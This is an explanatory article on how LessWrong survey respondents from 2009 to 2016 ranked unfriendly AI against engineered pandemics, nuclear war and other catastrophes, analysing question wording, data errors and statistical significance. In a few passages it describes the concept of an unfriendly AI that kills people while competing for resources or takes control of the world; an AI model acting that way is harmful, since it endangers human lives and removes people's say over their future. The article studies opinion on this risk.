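# How LessWrong readers ranked unfriendly AI among global catastrophes, 2009–2014

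## What were the LessWrong surveys, and who answered them?

LessWrong is a community blog about human reasoning that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, opened in early 2009. Scott Alexander, a regular contributor, surveyed its readers in 2009, 2011, 2012, 2013 and 2014. His questionnaires were long and covered topics from religion to relationships, but a small part of each concerned global catastrophe. Alexander asked readers how likely humanity was to reach 2100 without a catastrophe that kills more than 90% of people. In the later surveys, at least, he also asked which disaster was most likely to kill that many.

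The answers are an early record of how people who had encountered the argument for AI risk compared that risk with older fears such as nuclear war. In every year for which Alexander published a count, more respondents chose an engineered pandemic than unfriendly AI, even though Yudkowsky had built the site partly in the hope of making AI safer.

### From a mailing list to a community blog

The site grew out of a frustration that began on SL4, a mailing list Yudkowsky ran around 2001 for people interested in superintelligent machines and other radical technologies. According to LessWrong's *history of less wrong*, he found that many people there could not reason in ways he thought obvious. He tried and failed to teach them Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, and then turned to working on AI safety directly. When that also went more slowly than he wanted,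 he decided to teach the reasoning skills that AI safety research demands until a lasting culture had formed around them, and then return to the research with new recruits.

Yudkowsky taught publicly on Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors in human judgment. He and the economist Robin Hanson were its main writers from November 2006. In early 2009 Yudkowsky's posts there became the founding material of LessWrong, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's own blog. (The site's history dates the change to February; Alexander settled on about 5 March in Slate Star Codex's *Five Years and One Week of Less Wrong* (2014).) Readers call Yudkowsky's essays the Sequences, and Alexander later asked survey respondents how much of them they had read.

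The blog had close ties to the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky had co-founded to work on AI risk. The *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the institute's founding to July 2000. In an overview of its work, the institute said its purpose was to make sure that advanced machine intelligence benefits society, and that one of its aims was to "cultivate a broad community that can help us achieve our mission". Until about 2012 it ran rationality training alongside its research and an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. It then handed the training to a new organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), and the Summit to Singularity University. It also renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as MIRI (2013) explained in a strategy statement.

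Some outsiders found it hard to tell the blog and the Institute apart. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, received several requests for its opinion on donating to the Institute. GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) acknowledges that its knowledge of the subject came only from LessWrong, Overcoming Bias and conversations with the Institute's president, Michael Vassar.

### What readers meant by unfriendly AI

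Unfriendly AI was the community's term for a very capable AI whose goals conflict with human survival or welfare. The Institute hoped to build the opposite, friendly AI. According to 2011 notes published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Yudkowsky planned to attend a conference on general AI that year to make the connections he would need for a friendly AI team.

An "unfriendly" AI need not be malicious. On Yudkowsky's view, a machine could have a goal that has nothing to do with people and still kill them, because it would compete with them for resources and nobody could stop it. The stock example was a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Readers knew the example well enough by 2009 for Alexander to put it in his first questionnaire. He asked them about the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they both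 cooperate than if they both betray. *Survey Results* (2009) reports that 72% of the 133 people with a usable answer would cooperate with another LessWrong reader, and 42% of 126 would cooperate with a robot that loves paperclips.

The term "unfriendly AI" concerns the machine's own goals, so it doesn't cover harm from people who misuse an obedient AI. A respondent who feared that terrorists would design a virus with a computer's help would presumably have chosen a pandemic.

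There were good reasons to expect LessWrong readers to put unfriendly AI first. Yudkowsky had founded the site with AI in mind and had written most of what new readers were supposed to read. He and Hanson had argued on Overcoming Bias about the Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence transforms the world. Yudkowsky expected a single AI to improve itself very quickly, while Hanson expected change to spread more gradually through the economy. Of the 114 respondents in 2009 who had an opinion, 85 preferred Yudkowsky's version. One reader who commented on the 2011 results had expected people on the site to overestimate the danger, since worry about AI was part of the reason the site existed.

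The site's declared subject, though, was rationality, and plenty of people seem to have read it for that alone. In 2012 Alexander asked respondents to describe LessWrong in 140 characters and printed a sample of the replies in *2012 Survey Results*. They included "Social skills philosophy and AI theorists on the same site, not noticing each other" and "Robot god apocalypse cult spinoff from Harry Potter", a dig at Yudkowsky's popular Harry Potter fan fiction. Most of the others do not mention AI and describe a place to think more clearly, a place to meet clever people, or a site in decline.

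### How Alexander ran the surveys

Alexander, who wrote on LessWrong as Yvain, became a regular contributor soon after the site opened, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. In 2013 he started his own blog, Slate Star Codex. He ran the surveys in much the same way over the years. He posted a link to an online form, which anyone who saw the post could fill in, and some weeks later he closed the form and wrote up the results.

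In the *2011 Less Wrong Census Survey*, the post that opened that year's round, he promised to upvote everyone who commented that they had taken the survey, and he hoped other readers would upvote them too. Upvotes raise a user's karma, the site's running score of approval, and have no value elsewhere. The promise still drew many comments from people reporting that they had taken the survey, several of whom had registered an account for the occasion.

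There was no survey in 2010, apparently because nobody thought of it. Alexander wrote in 2011 that he had seen a comment mention "the most recent survey I know of" and realised it meant the one from May 2009. He kept the old questionnaire's structure so that he could compare results, but dropped some outdated questions. *This LessWrong Survey had the lowest turnout since Scott's original survey*, a later post by a reader, lists the turnout of every site-wide survey and the month its results appeared. The lengths of the rounds come from Alexander's write-ups.

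| Survey | Respondents | Days open | Results published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 166 | not stated | May 2009 |
| 2011 | 1,090 | 33 | December 2011 |
| 2012 | 1,195 | 23 | December 2012 |
| 2013 | 1,636 | 40 | January 2014 |
| 2014 | 1,503 | 27 | January 2015 |

The number of respondents rose more than sixfold between 2009 and 2011. Later differences are partly due to how long Alexander left the form open. In the final week of the 2012 survey, only about five new responses a day were coming in, and he estimated that even if it had run as long as the previous one, it would have ended with around 1,250. The increase in 2013 was real, since 1,506 people answered within the first 23 days, 26% more than in the whole 2012 round. The drop in 2014 was probably not a real decline, because Alexander calculated in *2014 Survey Results* that thirteen more days at about ten responses a day would have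 matched the 2013 total, though he thought ten a day was a generous assumption.

These were amateur surveys. In 2009 Alexander told readers that he was not a statistician and asked for corrections; he had sorted many free-text answers into the nearest category himself. In 2011 he changed the order of some questions after 104 people had answered, because readers had objected in the comments. At least one person who had already answered then filled in the form again and asked him to delete the earlier entry, so the form evidently did not prevent double answers. His write-ups also contain arithmetic errors, and where a count and a percentage disagree, the count is usually more reliable. In *2011 Survey Results*, for example, he gave the 234 people who had only glanced at the Sequences as 32.5% of the total, but 234 out of 1,090 is 21.5%.

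Alexander also released the data, which makes up for much of this. In 2009 he posted a spreadsheet after removing twelve people who wanted privacy, and he shuffled the rows so that nobody could match them to the order of the "I took it" comments. In 2011 he removed 160 people and sorted the rest by age. In 2013, 1,480 of the 1,636 respondents let him publish their answers, and he removed the submission times. Copies of the files for all five surveys are still online, so anyone can recount the answers. A recount will not match the published totals exactly, because the public files leave out people who asked for privacy. The 2011 file, for example, should hold about 930 people, compared with 1,090 in the write-up.

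### The respondents

The typical respondent was a man in his twenties who worked with computers or was still a student. The average age barely changed in five years, and at least 87% of respondents were men in every survey. From 2012, when Alexander began to report countries, more than half lived in the United States. Roughly four in ten were students, falling to 37% by 2014. A similar proportion named a computing field as their own, mostly practical work such as programming.

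| | 2009 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean age | 27.2 | 27.2 | 27.8 | 27.4 | 27.7 |
| Male | 96% | 89% | 89% | 89% | 87% |
| Field is AI | – | 3.9% | 3.3% | 2.9% | 2.8% |
| Read the site without posting or commenting | – | – | 46% | 49% | 50% |
| Had read about three quarters or more of the Sequences | – | 39% | 43% | 39% | 45% |

Only 39 to 47 respondents in each survey were in AI, and some of those were probably still in training, since so many respondents were students. The surveys therefore don't represent the opinion of AI researchers. Experts on the other dangers were just as scarce. In 2014 Alexander counted 42 people in AI, 29 in biology and 32 in medicine, so most respondents who compared an engineered virus with an unfriendly AI had no professional knowledge of either.

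About half of the respondents from 2012 on were lurkers, people who read the site without writing anything on it. In 2011 Alexander forgot to ask whether respondents had an account, so he could report only that 519 of the 1,090 had posted. Each year, 6% to 9% of respondents wrote full articles for the main section of the site. The opinions a visitor would have read on LessWrong therefore came from a fairly small part of the group that took the surveys.

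Exposure to Yudkowsky's writing varied just as widely. About four in ten had read most of the Sequences, and by 2014 more than a quarter had read all or nearly all of them. Each year from 2012 on, 7% or 8% had never heard of the Sequences until they reached the question. In 2009, Alexander asked instead how much of Overcoming Bias people had read, and from some vague replies ("Oh, most of it") he estimated an average of about half.

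Readers broadly supported the Institute, but most gave it no money. In 2014 Alexander asked them to rate their agreement with MIRI's mission from 1 to 5, and the 1,412 people who answered gave an average of 3.9. In 2012 he had asked about donations to the Institute and CFAR, and at least three quarters of the 961 people who answered had given nothing. The average was $309 a year, so a few large donors accounted for nearly all of the total.

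In both 2012 and 2013, about 39% of respondents said they had taken an earlier survey, and in 2014 about half did. Turnover was highest among lurkers. In 2012, about three quarters of them had not taken the previous year's survey, while about three quarters of those who wrote for the main section had. A change in the answers from one year to the next can therefore mean that readers changed their minds, or only that different readers took the survey.

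## What exactly did the surveys ask about catastrophe?

Alexander asked two questions about global catastrophe. In the top-risk question, he asked which disaster respondents thought was most likely to wipe out "greater than 90% of humanity before the year 2100". They could choose an engineered pandemic, a natural pandemic, unfriendly AI, nuclear war, environmental collapse, economic or political collapse, nanotechnology (molecular-scale machines) or an asteroid strike, or write in another answer. In 2013, 1,510 of the 1,636 respondents chose one of the eight listed disasters and 99 left the question blank, so the other 27 presumably wrote in an answer.

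Respondents answered the survival question with a percentage. In *2011 Survey Results*, Alexander summarised the statement they were judging as "Humanity will make it to 2100 without a catastrophe killing >90% of us", so a high number means optimism, although the heading on the form suggested the reverse. He did not ask how likely AI in particular was to cause the catastrophe.

### How the wording changed

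The questions changed little. When readers suggested improvements to the 2012 form, Alexander replied that he was reluctant to change existing questions. He explained that with a new question about politics, for instance, he could no longer tell whether the site had become more liberal. *2013 Census/Survey* (2013), where he invited changes for the next round, links to a draft that was "so far exactly the same as last year's". The top-risk question had the same wording in 2011 and 2012, and the survival question kept the same 90% threshold and date from 2009 to 2013.

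The 2009 form differs from the others. It asked about the most feared disasters, but Alexander published no count of the answers. One reader was perplexed by a respondent who named an asteroid strike as the most severe existential risk yet gave humanity only a 70% chance of surviving the century. Those answers are consistent if "severe" means "worst if it happens". They are strange if it means "most likely", because the most likely of eight disasters sharing a 30% risk would have at least a 3.75% chance, far more than astronomers would give an asteroid. The 2009 answers may therefore not be comparable with the later ones, even for someone who counts them from the spreadsheet.

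From 2011 on, the changes were mostly in the labels. The labels here come from Alexander's published results, and the wording on the survey forms may have differed slightly.

| | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name for the disasters | existential risks | catastrophe | global catastrophic risk |
| Environmental answer | ecological collapse | environmental collapse | environmental collapse including global warming |
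| Nanotechnology answer | nanotech | nanotech | nanotech/grey goo |

In the "grey goo" scenario, tiny machines copy themselves until they have consumed everything. The mention of global warming might have drawn extra votes to environmental collapse, but its share rose by less than one percentage point that year.

### What the answers measure

The top-risk question recorded one choice per person, not how strongly the person held it. Someone who thought unfriendly AI almost as likely as an engineered pandemic counted the same as someone who thought AI impossible, if both chose the pandemic. People who expected no catastrophe had no answer that fit their view. They could leave the question blank or pick the least unlikely disaster, so votes from people who thought the whole subject far-fetched can't be told apart from votes from people who were frightened.

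Respondents answered the survival question with a probability, but it covered all causes together, so the two answers combined still do not give a probability for AI. Suppose one respondent puts the chance of an engineered pandemic at 12%, unfriendly AI at 10% and each of the six other disasters at 3%, and assumes that at most one will happen. This respondent names the pandemic and gives humanity a 60% chance of survival. A second respondent puts unfriendly AI at 2% and everything else combined at 1%, so names AI and answers 97%. The results count only the second respondent as choosing AI, although the first thinks an AI catastrophe is five times as likely.

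Alexander could have avoided this by asking for a separate probability for each disaster. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) had done so a year before his first survey. It asked participants at an Oxford conference to guess the chance of each kind of disaster before 2100, with separate entries for superintelligent AI and engineered pandemics. Doing the same would have added at least eight numbers to an already long questionnaire, which Alexander was wary of lengthening.

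Readers also disagreed about what the top-risk question was for. One commenter on the 2011 results took it as a vote on the most worrisome danger. Another corrected them, saying that the question was about likelihood and that a person could consistently think unfriendly AI half as likely as nuclear war but a thousand times as bad. That person would have to choose nuclear war over AI on the survey, but might still give all their donations to the Singularity Institute.

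The question's cutoff date matters in a similar way. A respondent who was sure that unfriendly AI would destroy humanity in 2150, after the cutoff, had to name a different catastrophe.

The eight answers also overlap. An economic collapse could start a nuclear war, and an unfriendly AI could kill people with an engineered virus or with nanotechnology. Alexander gave no rule, so respondents had to decide whether to name the origin of the disaster or the weapon. In the AI case, most would presumably have named the AI.

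### Ninety per cent dead is not extinction

Readers often called the disasters on the list existential risks, and so did Alexander in 2011. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who popularized the term, uses it for risks of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's potential. By that definition, the number of deaths alone does not determine whether a disaster qualifies.

A reader who commented on the 2012 results gave two examples to show how much the definitions differ. In the first, a catastrophe kills 95% of people, but the survivors' descendants recover and settle the galaxy. This would pass Alexander's threshold, but it would not be an existential catastrophe, because humanity keeps its long-term future. In the second, a catastrophe kills only 5% of people but permanently prevents settlement beyond Earth, limiting growth forever. This could be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's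 definition, but Alexander's questions would not count it.

Before the 2012 survey opened, a reader of the draft objected that Alexander was using "X-risk", short for "existential risk", for anything that killed over 90% of the population, whether or not civilisation recovered. The reader proposed "global catastrophic risk" instead. Alexander's 2012 results have the heading "catastrophe", and by 2013 he had adopted the proposed term.

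The threshold is far short of extinction. There were about seven billion people in 2011, so a disaster that killed 90% of them would have left 700 million, roughly as many as were alive in the early eighteenth century. *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes* includes a later estimate by the researcher Luisa Rodriguez of how few survivors would make extinction more likely than not. Her best guess is between 80,000 and 8,000, so between 99.999% and 99.9999% of people would have to die first. This is one person's judgement, but even if the true number were a thousand times higher, 700 million survivors would still be well above it.

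The choice of threshold is especially important for AI. A virus tends to miss people who live on remote islands or have genetic resistance, whereas the unfriendly AI that Yudkowsky described would go on competing with survivors for resources. A respondent could therefore think an engineered pandemic more likely to kill 90% of humanity and unfriendly AI more likely to kill everyone. Sandberg and Bostrom's medians fit this pattern. Their participants gave an engineered pandemic a 10% chance of killing at least a billion people and a 2% chance of causing extinction, while superintelligent AI got 5% for both. The order of the two risks reverses somewhere between a billion deaths and extinction. Alexander's 90% threshold lies in that range, so the conference figures do not show which risk would have ranked higher there.

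Some AI catastrophes fit Bostrom's definition but would not have counted on the survey. If a machine took control of the world and left most people alive with no say in their future, humanity would lose its potential, but far fewer than 90% of people would die. The survey's 90% threshold probably made AI look less important than a question about existential risk would have, though nobody asked the same readers both questions.

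### Errors in the answers

The survival question had a misleading heading. One respondent in 2011 noticed that the form called it "p(xrisk)", the probability of an existential risk, when the question asked for the probability of avoiding one. The respondent worried that people in a hurry would answer the heading. If someone did so and entered 10 to mean a 10% chance of catastrophe, the data would show a 10% chance of survival. Such answers can't now be distinguished from those of people who really thought survival was that unlikely. The mismatch lasted for years, and the organiser of the 2024 census tried to fix it by adding a "NOT" to the question. A reader then complained that the question had two negatives.

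The people who analysed the data seem to have misread the heading too. The 2013 results list the average chance of survival as "P(Global catastrophic risk)", at 72.9%, which is close to the average in the other years. Taken literally, that label would mean LessWrong readers thought it very likely that nine in ten people would die before 2100. Alexander and Ozy, who helped with the statistics that year, remarked that people who believed in ideas such as living in a simulation were, "weirdly", slightly less likely to believe in catastrophic risk. The correlations were about −0.1, and since a high number meant survival, those people were in fact slightly more worried about a catastrophe than others.

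Something similar may have happened in 2011. Alexander wrote in *2011 Survey Results* that people who thought existential risk was high were more likely to believe in aliens, and that he had found the same thing in the previous survey. In 2009 he had reported the opposite, that respondents who thought aliens more likely to exist somewhere in the universe were also more confident that humanity would survive. The direction of any published correlation with the survival question therefore needs checking against the raw data.

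Alexander wanted percentages, but some people typed numbers such as .01. He did not know whether they meant 1% or 0.01%, so he could not simply multiply small numbers by a hundred. One respondent in 2011 said they had nearly typed 0.5 for 50%, and had used 0.5 elsewhere on the form to mean half of one per cent.

For the survival question, the difference between 1% and 0.01% hardly matters, since both mean near-certain disaster. Entering .8 for 80% is more harmful, because it records an optimist as expecting almost everyone to die. If one respondent in twenty did this, the average would fall by about four percentage points. The median would move much less, so it is the safer figure to use. People who answered a heading instead of the question would usually have lowered the average too, because most respondents thought survival more likely than not.

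Decimals can also make unrelated answers look correlated. Someone who types .9 for the chance of aliens and .8 for the chance of survival appears to doubt both, because the answers are read as percentages. A few dozen such people would make belief in aliens and confidence in survival appear to go together. A reader who reanalysed the 2011 answers avoided the problem by dropping everyone who had used decimals, rather than converting their answers. This left the 822 people who had answered at least one probability question and had used percentages. Later organisers warned on the form that 0.5 would count as one chance in two hundred.

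A smaller problem in 2011 was that Excel rounded every number to two decimal places. Alexander noticed and let it continue, reasoning that very small probabilities make no difference to an ordinary average. That is true of the survival question, where 99.999% and 100% are nearly the same answer. The rounding would matter for a geometric mean, which multiplies the answers together, because a single answer rounded to zero makes the result zero. By 2013 he was reporting figures as small as 0.000055%.

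Alexander left several questions out of the 2009 results because he did not know how to analyse their free-text answers. The question about the most severe risk was probably one of those questions.

### Did mentioning 2100 influence the answers?

In the 2011 survey, Alexander also asked for the year by which a technological singularity was as likely as not to have happened. At first this question came after the ones about catastrophe. A reader pointed out that people would already have seen the year 2100 and might anchor on it, guessing closer to 2100 than they otherwise would. Another person read that comment immediately before taking the survey and tried to resist the effect by thinking of 2090, 2110 and 1776, but still entered 2100.

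Alexander moved the question after 104 people had answered, and then compared their dates with those of later respondents. He used a t-test, which checks whether the averages of two groups differ by more than chance would explain. *2011 Survey Results* reports no significant difference, and the slight difference it found was in the opposite direction from the one anchoring would produce.

This is weak evidence that the order made no difference. The first 104 people were not a random sample, since those who answer a survey as soon as it opens are probably the site's most regular visitors. A t-test compares averages, and Alexander called the average singularity date useless because some people had entered enormous numbers. A handful of those would hide a shift of ten or twenty years, and he did not mention removing them before the test. The question was also confusing. He told people to leave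 it blank if they thought a singularity would never happen, and one respondent who thought it slightly less than 50% likely could not work out what to enter.

Alexander had announced the exact point of the change so that anyone with the data could check its effect, but he then sorted the public file by age, so nobody else could identify the first 104 responses. The test covered only the singularity dates. He reported no such comparison for the catastrophe questions, which most respondents in 2011 answered after being asked to think about a singularity.

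## How often did unfriendly AI come first?

Unfriendly AI did not come first in any count Alexander published. It came second in 2011 and 2014 and third in 2012 and 2013, and an engineered pandemic came first all four times. AI was third again in 2016, when other readers ran the next survey. The 2009 result is unknown because Alexander never published a count for that year.

The 2011 figures below come from *2011 Survey Results* and the 2014 figures from *2014 Survey Results*. The other two counts come from Alexander's write-ups for those years. Percentages are of everyone who took the survey, including people who skipped the question.

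| Disaster | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | 194 (17.8%) | 272 (22.8%) | 374 (22.9%) | 310 (20.6%) |
| Unfriendly AI | 180 (16.5%) | 160 (13.4%) | 233 (14.2%) | 244 (16.2%) |
| Nuclear war | 151 (13.9%) | 155 (13.0%) | 210 (12.8%) | 239 (15.9%) |
| Environmental collapse | 145 (13.3%) | 171 (14.3%) | 251 (15.3%) | 218 (14.5%) |
| Economic or political collapse | 134 (12.3%) | 137 (11.5%) | 175 (10.7%) | 151 (10.0%) |
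| Natural pandemic | 89 (8.2%) | 99 (8.3%) | 145 (8.9%) | 113 (7.5%) |
| Asteroid strike | 46 (4.2%) | 43 (3.6%) | 65 (4.0%) | 64 (4.3%) |
| Nanotechnology | 46 (4.2%) | 49 (4.1%) | 57 (3.5%) | 47 (3.1%) |
| None of these, or no answer | 105 (9.6%) | 109 (9.1%) | 126 (7.7%) | 117 (7.8%) |

Most of these percentages match the ones Alexander published, and all but one of the others differ from his by only a tenth or two of a point. Most of the small differences are in 2012, when he seems to have divided by about 1,183 people instead of 1,195, which gave him 23% for the engineered pandemic and 13.5% for AI. The exception is an error in his 2011 post, where he gave the 145 votes for ecological collapse as 12.3% of 1,090 instead of 13.3%. This makes ecological collapse look tied with economic or political collapse, which had 134 votes and was correctly listed at 12.3%. He probably typed the same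 number twice.

The bottom row includes people who wrote in their own answer. Alexander's examples from 2014 include Tumblr and "Friendly AI", and the latter does not count as a vote for unfriendly AI.

No disaster ever received as much as a quarter of the vote. The engineered pandemic ranked first with about one vote in five, and unfriendly AI received roughly one in six or seven.

In 2011, an engineered pandemic beat AI by only 14 votes, so AI would have won if eight people had switched to it from the pandemic. A recount from the public file could put AI first, because Alexander removed 160 people from that file at their request. This would happen if those 160 had favoured the pandemic by 15 votes or more. That is unlikely, since a typical group of 160 respondents would have favoured it by about two, but finding AI in first place in the public file would not necessarily indicate a mistake.

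### Could the gaps be due to chance?

Suppose the respondents were a random sample of LessWrong readers, and AI and an engineered pandemic were equally popular answers among all readers. The two counts would still differ a little, just as 100 tosses of a fair coin rarely produce exactly 50 heads.

In 2011, 374 people named either the pandemic or AI. If each was equally likely to name either, the number naming the pandemic would typically be within about 10 of 187. Each extra vote for the pandemic is also one fewer for AI, so the gap between the two varies twice as much, by about 19 votes. In general, the difference between two counts *A* and *B* has a standard error, or typical size under chance alone, of roughly the square root of *A* + *B*.

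| | Engineered pandemic | Unfriendly AI | Gap | Standard error | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 194 | 180 | 14 | 19.3 | 0.7 |
| 2012 | 272 | 160 | 112 | 20.8 | 5.4 |
| 2013 | 374 | 233 | 141 | 24.6 | 5.7 |
| 2014 | 310 | 244 | 66 | 23.5 | 2.8 |

The square root slightly overstates the error when the gap is large. A more exact formula subtracts the squared gap, divided by the number of respondents, before taking the root. This raises the 2012 figure from 5.4 to 5.5 and changes the other figures even less.

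Statisticians usually treat a gap of less than about two standard errors as compatible with chance. By that standard the 2011 result was a tie, since two equally popular answers would end up at least 14 votes apart about half the time. Chance would produce a gap as large as the one in 2014 about six times in a thousand, and gaps as large as those in 2012 and 2013 less than once in a million. The engineered pandemic's lead in those three years was therefore real, at least among the kind of people who took the survey.

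The people who skipped the question could not have changed the winner in 2012 or 2013. In 2012, 109 respondents named none of the eight disasters. If all of them had named AI, it would have had 269 votes, still three fewer than the pandemic. In 2013, AI would still have been 15 votes short with all the missing votes. AI could have won in 2014, but it would have needed at least 92 of the 117 missing votes if the rest had gone to the pandemic.

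AI's exact rank below the engineered pandemic is much less certain. In 2012 it was 11 votes behind environmental collapse and five ahead of nuclear war. In 2014 it came second, five votes ahead of nuclear war. From 2012 to 2014, no gap between any two of these three disasters reached two standard errors, so AI's rise from third to second between 2013 and 2014 doesn't show that it had overtaken environmental collapse among readers in general. It is safer to say that all three were about level, some way behind the pandemic.

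These calculations account only for chance in who responded. They can't correct for respondents choosing themselves. Many people also took the survey more than once, so the four results are not independent.

They also leave out most respondents, since only about a third named either an engineered pandemic or AI in any year. Nobody knows how the others would have compared the two. In 2014, 949 people named neither. If 508 of them, or 54%, thought AI the likelier of the two, then a majority of all respondents ranked AI above the engineered pandemic, even though more people named the pandemic. Some of those who named nuclear war or environmental collapse presumably did so because they thought AI far-fetched, which makes such a majority less likely. Still, the counts support only the claim that more people named the pandemic, not that most people thought it likelier than AI.

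### How the list of answers affected the ranking

Alexander offered respondents two pandemic answers, engineered and natural, but only one AI answer. A single pandemic answer would have had a much larger lead. Together, the two received 283 votes in 2011 (26%), 371 in 2012 (31%), 519 in 2013 (32%) and 423 in 2014 (28%). In 2012 and 2013 that was more than twice AI's total. Even the 2011 result would not have been close, because the combined lead over AI was 103 votes, or almost five standard errors.

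These sums probably understate how well a single pandemic answer would have done. A respondent who gave each kind of pandemic an 8% chance and AI a 10% chance had to name AI on Alexander's form, but would have named the pandemic, at 16%, on a form with one pandemic answer. Everyone who named either kind of pandemic would presumably have chosen the merged answer, and some people who had named something else would have joined them. So any effect of the split was in AI's favor, but the split did not change AI's place, because the natural pandemic was always well below AI.

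Alexander noticed this in 2011 and wrote that the two answers together made pandemics "the overwhelming leader". A reader of the 2012 results also added them up, was surprised that almost a third of respondents had chosen some kind of pandemic, and wondered whether the site's discussions of existential risk focused on the wrong subjects.

But someone could reasonably merge other answers too. Nuclear war and economic or political collapse are both failures of human institutions, and together they had 285 votes in 2011, two more than both pandemics combined. The combined pandemics led that pair in each of the next three years, with their smallest lead, 33 votes, in 2014. "Overwhelming" was therefore too strong for 2011, unless there is a reason to merge only the pandemics.

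The grouping most favourable to AI combines it with nanotechnology, another technology that did not yet exist in a dangerous form. Together they received 226 votes in 2011, more than the engineered pandemic. They received fewer votes than it in the other three years, though only 19 fewer in 2014. This grouping is harder to defend than the others because the grey goo scenario needs no intelligent machine. The pair also leads in 2011 only if the two pandemic options are counted separately.

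Engineered pandemics, AI and nanotechnology are all dangers from new technology, and together they took 43% or 44% of the votes for listed disasters in every survey from 2011 to 2014. AI had 43% of the group's votes in 2011, 33% in 2012, 35% in 2013 and 41% in 2014, while the engineered pandemic's share rose and then fell back. The pandemic had a large lead in 2012 even though the share of votes for new technologies hardly changed. The counts can't show whether individual readers switched from AI to the pandemic or whether different readers took the survey.

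AI's decline between 2011 and 2012 may also have been partly chance. Its share of all respondents fell by 3.1 percentage points, or about 2.1 standard errors. With eight disasters to compare, chance alone would produce at least one change of that size perhaps a quarter of the time. The engineered pandemic's rise of five points, or 2.9 standard errors, is harder to attribute to chance.

### The missing count for 2009

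Excluding the twelve people who wanted privacy, Alexander's 2009 spreadsheet should still contain responses from about 154 people, so someone could use it to make the count he left out.

Such a count would not settle much. If AI and the engineered pandemic had about the same shares as in later years, each would have received around 25 or 30 votes. The standard error of the difference would be about seven votes, so either could lead by a dozen votes by chance. Since the 2009 question may have been about the most severe disaster, AI could also have come first without readers thinking it the most likely.

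### What happened after 2014?

There was no survey in 2015. In spring 2016 a group of other readers ran one based on Alexander's 2014 questionnaire. They were particularly interested in what they called the LessWrong diaspora, the people who had moved from the site to related blogs and forums, and they encouraged readers to share the link with friends. They received 3,083 responses, about twice as many as Alexander got in 2014.

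The top-risk question still had its old wording. According to *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis*, 355 people named an engineered pandemic, 326 nuclear war, 271 unfriendly AI and 252 environmental collapse. The pandemic led AI by 3.4 standard errors, so its lead was probably not chance. Nuclear war led AI by 2.3 standard errors. In Alexander's four counts, nothing but an engineered pandemic had been so clearly ahead of AI.

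The analysis reports that AI gained one percentage point on 2014, rising from 16.2% to 17.2%. This increase is an illusion. Alexander had divided by everyone who took the survey, but the 2016 percentages are shares of the 1,577 people who answered this question. The fairest comparison is between people who named one of the eight listed disasters, since both surveys counted them in the same way. Among them AI had 17.6% in both years. The four most popular answers look like this when calculated on that basis throughout:

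| Share of votes for listed disasters | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | 19.7% | 25.0% | 24.8% | 22.4% | 23.0% |
| Unfriendly AI | 18.3% | 14.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| Nuclear war | 15.3% | 14.3% | 13.9% | 17.2% | 21.1% |
| Environmental collapse | 14.7% | 15.7% | 16.6% | 15.7% | 16.3% |

Nuclear war seems to have gained support, though by 3.9 points rather than the 4.8 given in the analysis. Its author could not decide whether new respondents or world events caused the increase. Unfriendly AI fell to third place because more people named nuclear war, not because its own support changed.

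Unlike the earlier counts, the 2016 count suffers from a low response rate. Only about half of the people who took the survey answered the top-risk question, compared with at least 92% in 2014. The organisers knew from the 2014 data that people answer fewer questions towards the end of a long form, and many of those who started in 2016 evidently gave up or skipped ahead. The true figure for AI among all 3,083 would be lower than 17.6% if people with a strong interest in AI were more likely to persist, and higher if they were less likely to.

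After that the surveys became much smaller, with about 300 respondents in 2017 and 61 in 2020, and the ranking disappeared from the results. *2022 Survey Results*, which covers 186 people, includes the survival question but no count of the most likely disaster. The 2023 results, with 558 respondents, have no such count either, though the organiser did ask when AI would be able to do the intellectual work of human experts. Before the next survey he posted a draft of the form and invited criticism for a month (*2024 Unofficial LW Community Census, Request for Comments*, 2024), so readers could have asked him to restore the ranking.

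Unfriendly AI had probably gained votes by 2022. That year, 18% of respondents who gave a field worked in AI or studied it, compared with 2.8% in 2014. The median guess for the year of the Singularity had moved from 2090 to 2043, and the average estimate of humanity's chance of avoiding a catastrophe had fallen from 72% in 2014 to 59%. By 2023 the organiser was asking readers whether it had been good for the world that LessWrong had filled up with material on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

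None of these results shows that respondents considered AI the most likely disaster. The 2022 respondents had recently lived through the COVID-19 pandemic and rapid progress in AI, either of which could have made them more worried about the rest of the century. The 2022 group was also an eighth the size of the 2014 group, so the two may have differed in many other ways.

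## Why did most readers name something else, and who named AI?

The 2011 result surprised some readers when Alexander published it. One pointed out that 38.5% of respondents had read at least three quarters of the Sequences, yet only 16.5% had named unfriendly AI. The reader suggested that the issue was too hard for most people to grasp, that the Singularity Institute had explained it badly, or that the crowd was right. Others thought the wording was a better explanation, because the question set a deadline and asked only about likelihood.

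### Did readers expect AI to arrive too late?

Respondents who expected advanced AI only after 2100 had little reason to name unfriendly AI. Answers to the singularity question give a rough idea of how many there were. The 2009 and 2011 dates below come from *2011 Survey Results* and the 2014 dates from *2014 Survey Results*.

| Survey | Earliest quarter of answers, up to | Median | Latest quarter of answers, from | Years from survey to median |
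|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | – | 2067 | – | 58 |
| 2011 | 2050 | 2080 | 2150 | 69 |
| 2014 | 2060 | 2090 | 2150 | 76 |

In both 2011 and 2014, between a quarter and half of the people who gave a date for the singularity put it after 2100. Another 326 people gave no date in 2014, some presumably because they expected no singularity.

One commenter on the 2011 results reasoned this way. They had entered 2350 as their singularity date, though they thought the chance of a singularity ever happening was less than 50%. They wrote that if neither a friendly nor an unfriendly AI was likely by 2100, they would hardly name unfriendly AI when something else had a solid chance of killing 90% of humanity first.

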